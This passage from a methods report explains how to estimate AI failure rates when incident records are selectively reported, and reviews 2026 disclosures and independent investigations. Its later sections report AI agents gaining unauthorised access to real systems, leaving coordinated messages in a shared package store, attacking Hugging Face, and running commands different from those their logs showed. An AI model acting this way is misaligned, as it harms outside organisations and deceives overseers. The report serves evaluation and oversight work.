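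Souly's older results have the same pattern. Against GPT-4o, the best of 37 jailbreaks averaged 0.74 out of 1, but choosing the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95. Some of that gain may come from picking answers that the judge happened to overrate.

The right figure depends on who the evaluator is worried about. The success rate for a single try is most relevant to an ordinary user who tries something once. For a determined attacker with time to experiment, the relevant figure is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting within a realistic number of tries. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every setting, which lets readers work out either figure. This takes little extra work, because a researcher who reports the best setting has already run the others.

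### Bounties and competitions that log every attempt

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can leave out failed attempts just as published jailbreaks do, because the company doesn't pay for them. The company may also decide which reports to publish. A competition that records every attempt is much better in this respect, because an evaluator can count failures as well as successes, but its rules still affect who takes part and what they try. The following example is invented, and the effects are inferred from the incentives.

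Suppose a competition logs 200,000 attempts, of which 4,000 (2%) succeed. Ten experts made 20,000 of the attempts and succeeded 3,000 times, or 15%. Beginners made the other 180,000 and succeeded 1,000 times, or about 0.6%. If the organisers advertise more widely the next year and the number of beginners doubles, the overall rate will fall to 1.3% even though the model is the same. A company could use these accurate figures to present the drop as an improvement.

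The payment rules also affect which attacks entrants try and report. If only the first person to break each task gets a prize, entrants will rush to the easy tasks and abandon a task once somebody has broken it. If every success earns money, the best strategy is to find one weakness and exploit it hundreds of times, which raises the success rate without revealing anything new. If the prize is only for a single attack that works on every task, people have little reason to submit attacks that work on half of them. Such a bounty could end with no winner and no reports, even if entrants found many attacks that worked on some of the tasks.

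Entry rules also keep some people out. A company that invites only vetted researchers will not see what criminals would try, and researchers who lack legal protection may stay away. People who can earn more by selling a weakness privately have little reason to enter. The log will be complete for those who took part, but they may be very different from the people who will attack the model after its release.

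A full log allows some fair comparisons. If the same entrants attack two models under the same rules, for the same prizes and with the same number of tries, a difference in success rates probably reflects the models. Comparing each entrant's results on the two models also removes the effect of extra beginners. The organisers should assign the models at random, because entrants who can choose will spend their time on whichever one they expect to break.

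## Correcting and bounding estimates from selected cases

Few evaluators have a log of every attempt, as a competition does. Most want to estimate how often a system fails but have only cases that someone selected. The statistical methods below, starting with the one that assumes least, each rely on an assumption about the missing cases. Stronger assumptions give more precise estimates, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

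### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a company shares the logs of 5% of its agent's runs, and the agent failed in 4% of those. The failures in the logs make up 0.2% of all runs. At best, none of the other runs failed. At worst they all did, which adds 95 percentage points. If p is the share of runs seen and r is the failure rate among them, the overall rate lies between

pr and pr + 1 − p

which here means between 0.2% and 95.2%. The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of runs that nobody outside the company saw. The calculation assumes only that p is known and that the evaluator labelled the visible runs correctly.

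The economist Charles Manski made such bounds a standard tool. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried them on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because the ranges were so wide. The same arithmetic produced the almost useless range for denied insurance claims.

Bounds become more useful when the evaluator can defend a claim about the unseen cases. Manski and Molinari (2020) relied on such a claim in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* to bound the rate in Illinois in April 2020, when only about 0.5% of the state's residents had been tested. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so untested people were probably infected no more often than tested ones. Under that assumption, between 0.1% and 51.7% of the state's population had been infected.

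If unseen agent runs fail no more often than the seen ones, the agent's failure rate is at most 4%. This assumption is reasonable when people share logs because something went wrong. But a company choosing which logs to publish has a reason to pick good ones, so the unseen runs probably fail at least as often. The overall rate is then at least 4% and could be as high as 95.2%.

An evaluator can also assume a limit on how selective the sample is, an approach that *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) develops for infections. If unseen runs fail between half and twice as often as seen ones, the overall failure rate is between 2.1% and 7.8%.

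Labelling errors widen the range. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive tests were always right but that 10% to 40% of negative ones were wrong. Their formula would have given Illinois an upper limit of about 20% if negative tests had been reliable too. If an AI judge reads the agent's logs and up to 5% of the runs it passes actually failed, the 4% upper limit rises to 8.8%.

The same method works for disputed labels. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 33% of the 380 records in which an agent acted are labelled as involving realised harm. Some of those labels are debatable, and the share ranges from 27% if every debatable case is counted as no harm to 42% if every one is counted as harm.

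Leaving out mild cases also inflates estimates of severity. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but Manski and Molinari calculated that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%. A catalogue that misses minor AI failures will similarly overstate the share of failures that end in serious harm.

More data about the cases with missing outcomes can narrow the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) considers customers who leave no rating but whose chat transcripts are available, and uses language models to extract information from the transcripts. An evaluator who has logs but few complaints could try the same approach on the logs.

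The best way to check an assumption that narrows the bounds is to examine a small random sample of the unseen runs. If 20 of 200 sampled runs failed, the claim that unseen runs fail at most 4% of the time would be very hard to defend.

### Weighting by reporting probability

If an evaluator knows roughly how likely each kind of failure is to be reported, dividing by that probability gives an estimate of the true number:

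estimated failures = recorded failures / reporting probability

| | Recorded | Reporting probability | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| Mundane | 20 | 1% | 2,000 |

Dramatic failures make up 71% of the record but only 5% of the estimated total.

Nearly all of that total comes from assuming that 1% of mundane failures are reported. If the true figure were 2%, there would be 1,000 mundane failures, and if it were 0.5%, there would be 4,000. The number of reports also varies by chance, and 20 could easily have been 12 or 28. Each mundane report counts for 100 failures, so a single hoax adds 100 to the estimate. A kind of failure with no reports gets an estimate of zero, however common it is.

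Mengesha and colleagues give the real example of cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about these scams in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so multiplying the complaints by 20 would give roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

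Those figures are probably too high. The surveys covered consumer fraud in general, while the people who complained about these scams in 2024 lost nearly $140,000 each on average. Someone who loses that much is more likely to complain than someone who loses $50. If the victims who didn't complain had lost as much on average, the total for 2024 would have been about $116 billion. The increase of about half between the two years doesn't depend on the 4.8% being right, as long as the share of victims who complain stayed the same.

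Weighting for unreported cases can reverse a comparison. Driverless cars log even minor collisions, but human drivers often don't report theirs. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), from the driverless-taxi company, cites a 2010 NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that damage only property are not reported to police. Suppose police records show 4 such crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet logs 6, so the fleet's rate appears 50% higher. Dividing the human rate by 40%, the share of crashes reported, raises it to 10, which makes the fleet's rate 40% lower.

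Correcting for under-reporting favors driverless-car companies, so it helps to check the result against a record with different gaps. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two comparisons. One corrected for under-reporting and found that Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The other used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The two records probably don't share all the same errors, so their agreement is reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), another comparison with human drivers, gives upper and lower bounds to account for uncertainty about which crashes police would hear of.

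Weighting has failed if it produces an impossible estimate, such as 2,000 failures in 1,500 uses. The estimate is also unreliable if removing two or three reports changes the conclusion.

### Capture–recapture

Two lists of failures can provide information about the failures missing from both. Suppose one database holds 200 failures, another holds 150, and 30 are in both. The first database caught 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all failures as well, there were 1,000 altogether:

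total = first list × second list / number on both lists

The two lists contain 320 different failures, so 680 are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and human-rights researchers use it to count deaths.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the method's classic assumptions and applies a newer version of it to deaths in Gaza. The population must not change while the lists are compiled. Every case must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and the matching of cases between lists must be free of errors.

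AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they violate several of these assumptions. The invented examples below show what can happen.

| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both lists favour dramatic failures | 280 | 280 | 104 | 754 | 2,000 |
| Each list has its own speciality | 240 | 240 | 36 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
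| Independent lists, but 4,000 failures can never be reported | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the second row, each list includes half of the 400 dramatic failures and 5% of the 1,600 dull ones. In the third, each list includes 30% of the 600 failures in its own field and 10% of the 600 in the other's. An analyst could correct the estimates in both rows by applying the formula to each kind of failure separately and adding the results. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea for cases with many measured characteristics. This approach needs plenty of data, because a small overlap between the lists makes the estimate sensitive to single cases. Only four dull failures appear on both lists, and with five, the estimate of dull failures would fall from 1,600 to 1,280.

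No method can correct the estimate in the last row, because its data are identical to those in the first. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that any estimate of the total needs an assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to those on none. This assumption cannot be tested using the lists, so models that fit the data equally well can give very different totals.

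With two lists, the estimate depends on one unknown number, θ (theta), the factor by which being on the first list multiplies the odds of being on the second. The number of failures on neither list is 680 × θ. Adding the 320 failures on at least one list gives a total of 1,000 if θ is 1, 2,360 if θ is 3, and 660 if θ is 0.5. All three values of θ fit the data perfectly, so an estimate should show the total for every plausible θ.

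A third list shows how the first two depend on each other, but only among its own cases. Suppose 20 of its cases are on both of the first two lists, 20 are on the first but not the second, 20 are on the second but not the first, and 60 are on neither. Then θ is (20 × 60) / (20 × 20) = 3. Among cases missing from the third list, 30 are on both of the others, 60 are only on the first, and 80 are only on the second. If θ is also 3 there, the estimated number of failures on no list is 3 × 60 × 80 / 30 = 480. Treating the first two lists as independent would give 160. But nobody can check that θ is the same in both groups, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the corresponding assumption is harder to interpret with more than three lists.

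The chatbot self-harm cases show how badly the method could mislead. For 2025, the AI Incident Database held six cases about individuals, and three remained in the OECD's monitor after Mengesha and colleagues cleaned its data. The formula gives a total of 18 if the two collections share one case and 6 if they share three. But the team estimated that about 4 million conversations went badly that year. The formula could at best estimate the number of cases that might have made the news, and hardly any bad conversations do.

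*The Agent Incident Registry* rightly warns that the duplicate reports in its search cannot show how many events nobody disclosed, because its sources overlap and were not a random sample. In any such data, very different totals from different pairs of lists are a warning sign.

Repeated cases can also help to estimate how many kinds of failure testers have yet to see. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure:

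kinds of failure seen exactly once / number of sessions

If 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 1.2%. A developer who recalculates this estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop after a lucky run, when the estimate is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the limit was tighter than one from a simple correction for repeated checking.

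The basic version requires the test inputs to be a random sample of the system's eventual use, and an extension allows for known differences between the two. The method would not work on a public incident database, where volunteers prefer new stories and editors merge repeats, so common failures would look as if they had happened once.

### Heckman's correction and missing outcomes

Sometimes an evaluator has information about every use of a system but knows the outcome only for some. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for this situation, based on two equations. One describes who reports, and the other describes the outcome. For a customer who may report how many hours it took to correct an agent's work:

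the customer reports if zγ + u > 0

hours = xβ + e

The measured factors that affect reporting are z, and those that affect the hours are x. The weights γ (gamma) and β (beta) measure how much these factors matter, and u and e are unmeasured influences. If customers with more to correct are also more inclined to complain, u and e are correlated and the reported hours will be too high.

Heckman assumed that u and e follow a joint normal distribution. Let ρ (rho) be their correlation, σ the standard deviation of e, and 1 the standard deviation of u. Then

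average reported hours = xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The correction λ (lambda) grows as reporting becomes rarer. It is 0.80 when half of customers report and 1.75 when a tenth do.

Suppose the company randomly gives some customers a one-click form and others a long one. Half of the first group report, averaging 11.6 hours, and 10% of the second group report, averaging 13.5. The form can't have changed the agent's work, so the gap must come from who replied. Dividing the 1.9-hour gap by the difference in λ, 0.95, gives ρσ = 2. Subtracting 2 × 0.80 from the first group's 11.6 gives a true average of 10 hours.

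The method needs a variable that affects reporting but not the outcome, and the form provides one. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the exact shape of λ. Suitable variables are rare when reporting is strategic, because a company can link them to the outcome, for example by offering an easy form only to its happiest customers.

Even with a good variable, the answer depends on the assumption of normality. The table keeps the reported averages the same and changes the shape of u, customers' unmeasured willingness to report. (The last column uses reported averages of 13.5 and 14.8 hours, which the normal model predicts for a true average of 10.)

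| Shape of u | True average, if 50% and 10% report | True average, if 10% and 2% report |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.2 hours | −1.5 hours |
| Normal | 10.0 hours | 10.0 hours |
| Exponential | 10.8 hours | 11.6 hours |

Each answer fits the reported averages exactly. When half of customers report, the assumed shape of u's distribution makes a modest difference to the estimate. When few report, it can produce an impossible estimate like the negative figure, which at least shows that the uniform shape is wrong. Analysts can't observe the true shape directly, just as they can't observe the distribution of disputes that Gelbach discusses.

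Most AI incident databases can't support this method because they contain no information about unreported uses. Where the method can be used, its estimate is suspect if it changes a lot when the analyst tries another shape.

In other data, a decision determines which outcomes can happen. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives bail and credit as examples. If a judge detains a defendant, the court doesn't learn whether he would have missed a hearing, and if a bank denies a loan, it doesn't learn whether the applicant would have defaulted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) attributes to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

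AI agents that need human approval produce the same kind of gap. Suppose reviewers approve 900 of an agent's 1,000 requests, and 18 of the approved actions do damage. Nobody knows whether the 100 rejected actions would have done damage. The worst-case bounds on the share of harmful requests are 1.8%, if none of them would have, and 11.8%, if all of them would have.

An estimate of 2% would assume that refused requests are as safe as approved ones, which is doubtful because reviewers presumably refused them for a reason. An analyst could instead compare only requests that look alike in the logs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single estimate this way. Among requests that look alike, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and requests of every kind must have some chance of approval. The first condition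 fails if reviewers act on warning signs that the logs don't record.

The second condition fails if reviewers always refuse a certain kind of request, because those requests then have no outcomes to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. They suggest using the consistency of experts' decisions to infer some of the missing outcomes. That is sensible if the experts are good judges of danger, but reviewers whose employer rewards fast approvals might be consistently wrong.

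Differences between reviewers can narrow the bounds with fewer assumptions. Suppose the company assigns requests to reviewers at random, and a more lenient team approves 980 of its 1,000 requests, of which 26 do damage. Only the 20 requests it did not approve have unknown outcomes, so between 2.6% and 4.6% of requests are harmful.

### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who can't correct a bias can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose complete logs show that chatbot A gives harmful advice to 2% of its users and chatbot B to 1%, a risk ratio of 2. But a larger share of A's users may be in crisis, and such users may be more likely to get harmful advice from any chatbot.

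Let R₁ be how many times as common such users are on A as on B, and R₂ how many times as likely they are to get harmful advice. The most that this difference could multiply the risk ratio by is

R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

If both numbers are 2, the result is 1.33, as in an example from *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020). The difference in users could then explain part of the ratio, but A would still be at least 1.5 times as risky.

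Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this into a single number, the E-value. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, it is the smallest strength that both links would need in order to explain the whole result:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio (RR) is 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To explain this ratio fully, users in crisis would have to be 3.41 times as common on A and 3.41 times as likely to get harmful advice, though one link could be weaker if the other were stronger. For ratios below 1, analysts first divide 1 by the ratio.

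*How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations* also calculates an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest no effect. If the interval around the ratio of 2 starts at 1.2, that E-value is only 1.69. A fairly modest difference between users would then be enough to make the data consistent with equally safe chatbots.

The E-value is the wrong test if the evaluator has data only on reported failures. If A's failures are twice as likely to be reported as B's, two equally safe chatbots will have a recorded ratio of 2. A twofold difference in reporting could therefore explain a recorded ratio of 2, and an evaluator who relied on the E-value of 3.41 would be too confident. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) derives limits for selection in medical studies. For simple counts of reports, dividing the recorded ratio by the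 ratio of reporting probabilities is enough.

Biases can also combine. The difference in users that multiplies the risk by 1.33, together with failures that are 1.5 times as likely to be reported, would fully explain a recorded ratio of 2, though neither would look very worrying alone. A comparison fails this kind of test if a known difference is large enough to explain it. Such a difference could still exist when the E-value is high.

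### Trends when reporting is stable

An evaluator who can't estimate how often a system fails may still be able to tell whether it is getting safer. If the reporting probability hasn't changed,

change in failure rate = change in recorded failures / change in exposure

Twice as many recorded failures from four times as much use would mean that the failure rate had halved.

Mengesha and colleagues use a version of this method that doesn't require counts of reports. They estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods from whatever sources are available, then sort the trend into four categories. A trend is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use falls. If use is shrinking, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls. Trends that are too uncertain or too flat are "unclassifiable".

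For chatbots and self-harm, the team started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to American users of all chatbots, who grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave a threefold rise in conversations, from 4 million to 12 million.

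To estimate how many conversations went badly, the team used OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations, from which it inferred that about 60% of answers were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. By this estimate, bad conversations rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the team classified the trend as mitigating.

The 58.6% weight on that classification, against 9.8% for escalating, depends on the team's judgment that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, the model gives a probability of about 82% that harm per conversation fell and 14% that it rose. The method treats only the difference between these probabilities as classifiable, and splits it between the two classifications in proportion to their probabilities. This makes the 58.6% deliberately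 cautious, but it would fall to about 39% if the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

The calculation has a more basic weakness. The team calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share that went badly. Dividing harm by the number of conversations mostly undoes that multiplication and leaves OpenAI's test results. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore largely OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to every other company's. It may well be true, but the usage estimate adds little evidence for it.

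In the AI Incident Database, cases about individuals rose from two to six, in proportion to the number of conversations. If reporting had been stable, this would mean that harm per conversation had not changed, contrary to the team's estimate. For that estimate to be right, a bad conversation must have become about 1.8 times as likely to reach the database. This is quite possible after a year of lawsuits and news coverage, but the counts are too small to prove it.

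When reporting is strategic, a change in the failure rate can itself change the probability that a failure is reported. Suppose a company's failures double from 100 to 200 while use stays the same. Its lawyers become alarmed and start offering settlements that require silence, so the reporting probability falls from 20% to 8%. Recorded failures fall by 20%, from 20 to 16, even though the system fails twice as often. There is no particular reason to expect a passive change, such as a volunteer editor going on holiday, to move reporting in the opposite direction to the failure rate.

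The organisations that contribute to a data set can also change. In Verizon's yearly reports, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects noise and a different mix of organisations supplying data.

A comparison series can reveal some of these changes. Suppose use of two models stays constant while failure reports double for a new model and rise by half for an old, unaltered one. If the same people report both models' failures, the old model's increase suggests that the share of failures reported rose by half, and that the new model's failure rate rose by a third rather than doubling. This works only if whatever changed reporting affected both models equally. A company that is defending only its new model in court may well be withholding reports of only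 that model's failures.

### Choosing a method

The worst-case bounds are worth calculating first because they may settle the decision. If a hospital requires an agent to fail in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a lower bound of 0.2% is enough to reject it, even though the upper bound is 95.2%. If the decision depends on where the true failure rate lies between the bounds, which method to use depends on what else the evaluator knows.

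| What the evaluator has | Method to try | When to give no estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for a known share of uses | Bounds, narrowed according to who chose that share | The remaining range includes both safe and unsafe rates |
| Reports, and a survey or audit of how often people report | Weighting | The survey covered a different kind of harm, or some kinds are never reported |
| Two or more lists from separate sources | Capture–recapture for each kind of failure, with a range of values for θ | Most of the failures could never reach any list |
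| Data on every use, outcomes for some, and a random influence on reporting | Heckman's correction, with the bounds beside it | Other distributions give a different decision |
| A ratio between two systems | Sensitivity analysis | A plausible difference in reporting or users could explain the ratio |
| Failures and exposure for two periods | Trend | Laws, lawsuits or company policy changed reporting in between |

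The evaluator should choose the assumption before seeing the resulting estimate, and explain why it suits this record. Otherwise, a developer and its critics can each find a respectable method that produces the number they want.

Sometimes it is better to give no estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend this when nobody can justify an assumption about the missing cases. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues abstain if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree. They tried to find out whether police use of facial recognition was causing more wrongful arrests in the United States. One count of documented cases stayed at two a year from 2022 to 2024, but matching entries in the AI Incident Database implied 6 wrongful arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. Nobody keeps a full inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of them.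 The team did not classify the trend in harm or the overall trajectory, and suggested asking experts or requiring the police to disclose more.

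## Obtaining records that interested parties have not filtered

Statistical corrections can only partly fix a record that interested parties have already filtered. Sometimes it is better to get different data, either by persuading a developer to give access to its files or by learning about its failures from someone else. Both happened in 2026, and what outsiders learned differed from what the developers had published.

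### What outsiders found

In August, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Misaligned models are ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

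The rating stayed the same, but the reason for it changed. Limited ability protects people only until the next model, whereas good monitoring might keep working. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without raw data, so the withheld examples were still ones that Anthropic had noticed and written up.

METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

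An outsider's request can also lead a company to failures it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had skipped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

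Finding all four again is only mildly reassuring. A search that catches 47% of such cases would find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search.

OpenAI took longer to recognise a failure of its own. In July 2026 it was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But since May, agents in training had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages they could all reach. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then repaired the flaw they had used. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the clean-up also wiped the messages, but that the staff responsible did not know the agents had a message board. By 8 July agents had set up another one,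 and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from a talk that OpenAI gave. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July it discovered that agents had broken into OpenAI's infrastructure, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.

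Even without the public announcement, OpenAI might have worked out from the credentials that it was responsible for the attack. But the public knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could no longer keep the whole incident secret. A victim with poorer monitoring might have noticed nothing, and OpenAI could then have chosen whether to disclose the attack.

### The limits of an invited investigation

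OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, excluding the earlier incidents in training, and could redact anything not already public.

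The original plan allowed two days on site. After the team questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and later noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only then. For example, the team had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work.

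The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. According to MINT Research, the agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the break-in, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. The mistakes may not have been deliberate, but an investigator would normally avoid relying on a suspect's analysis of the evidence.

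METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. A more serious problem is that METR needs companies to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced decisions about drafting and redactions. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but it also shows how selection can affect an independent evaluator who has no wish to protect the company.

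METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR accepts these investigations could take weeks or months.

### Why developers withhold evidence, and what they publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic also kept specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public risk report so that they would not end up in search indexes or training data. This is sensible, because a model that had read about a weakness might exploit it.

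Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld an example because it was dangerous to publish or because it was embarrassing, and examples that reveal a weakness in monitoring are often both.

In its reports, METR tries to limit the problem by stating whether the company removed anything important. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence shows. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, makes a related objection in *Evidence about risk should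 be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

The terms of access have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment claims, though it did not, and it redacted nothing. Under the arrangement it announced that month, six METR evaluators get access similar to an employee's, and the company cannot block their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). A veto can bias the record even if every published review is uncensored, because readers never see the reviews it blocked.

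Developers now publish a lot about their own failures. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face covers earlier incidents in training as well as the attack. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Most journalists led with the misalignment rating instead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer can therefore disclose a failure in a long document without many people hearing about it.

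The most useful disclosures give the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to that test, in which the institute had allowed internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A model that recognises a test can also affect what testers observe, so fewer flagged cases need not mean fewer failures.

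### Which filters each remedy removes

The table uses the filters from the section on how a failure reaches a database to compare six methods of getting better records. The assessments are inferences from how each method works.

| Remedy | What it removes or weakens | What can still distort the record |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs with random audits | Recording, disclosure and capture | Harm that happens after the logged run, or a bad definition of failure |
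| Tests registered before they are run | Disclosure of only the good results | The developer's choice of which tests to register |
| Independent evaluators with internal access | Detection, and disclosure to the evaluators | Redactions, limited scope and the wish to be invited back |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Disclosure by people who fear a lawsuit or a ban | Unreported failed attempts, and models that outsiders cannot use |
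| Confidential voluntary reporting | Disclosure by people who fear blame | People's reasons for reporting, and unknown exposure |
| Mandatory reporting | Disclosure by companies | Failures that companies never notice, legal thresholds and official secrecy |

Only the audit can by itself give a failure rate for ordinary use. Suppose a company's agent has completed a million runs, and the company has reported 100 failures. An auditor picks 2,000 runs at random from the full log and finds four failures. That suggests about 2,000 failures in total, of which the company reported one in twenty. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 550 to 5,100 failures, but even the lower figure is more than five times the number the company reported.

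Random audits are much less useful for rare failures. If an auditor reads 3,000 random runs and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%, because the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly three divided by the sample size. Anthropic's first scan covered about 472 million transcripts. If a random sample of 3,000 of those contained no failures, the full set could still contain about 472,000.

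Auditors can improve their estimate by sampling suspicious runs at a higher rate, if they know each run's chance of selection. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of the million runs. If auditors sample 500 of the flagged runs and find 50 failures, about 1,000 of the flagged runs failed. If they sample 1,500 of the unflagged runs and find no failures, up to about 2,000 of the unflagged runs could still have failed. The total is between about 1,000 and 3,000, and most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs.

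An audit also needs complete and accurate logs. An auditor can check completeness by comparing the number of logged runs with billing records or computing use. Accuracy may be harder to check. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent ran one command while appearing to run another. This spoofing was small in scale, but a developer should still keep a copy of its logs where agents can't alter them.

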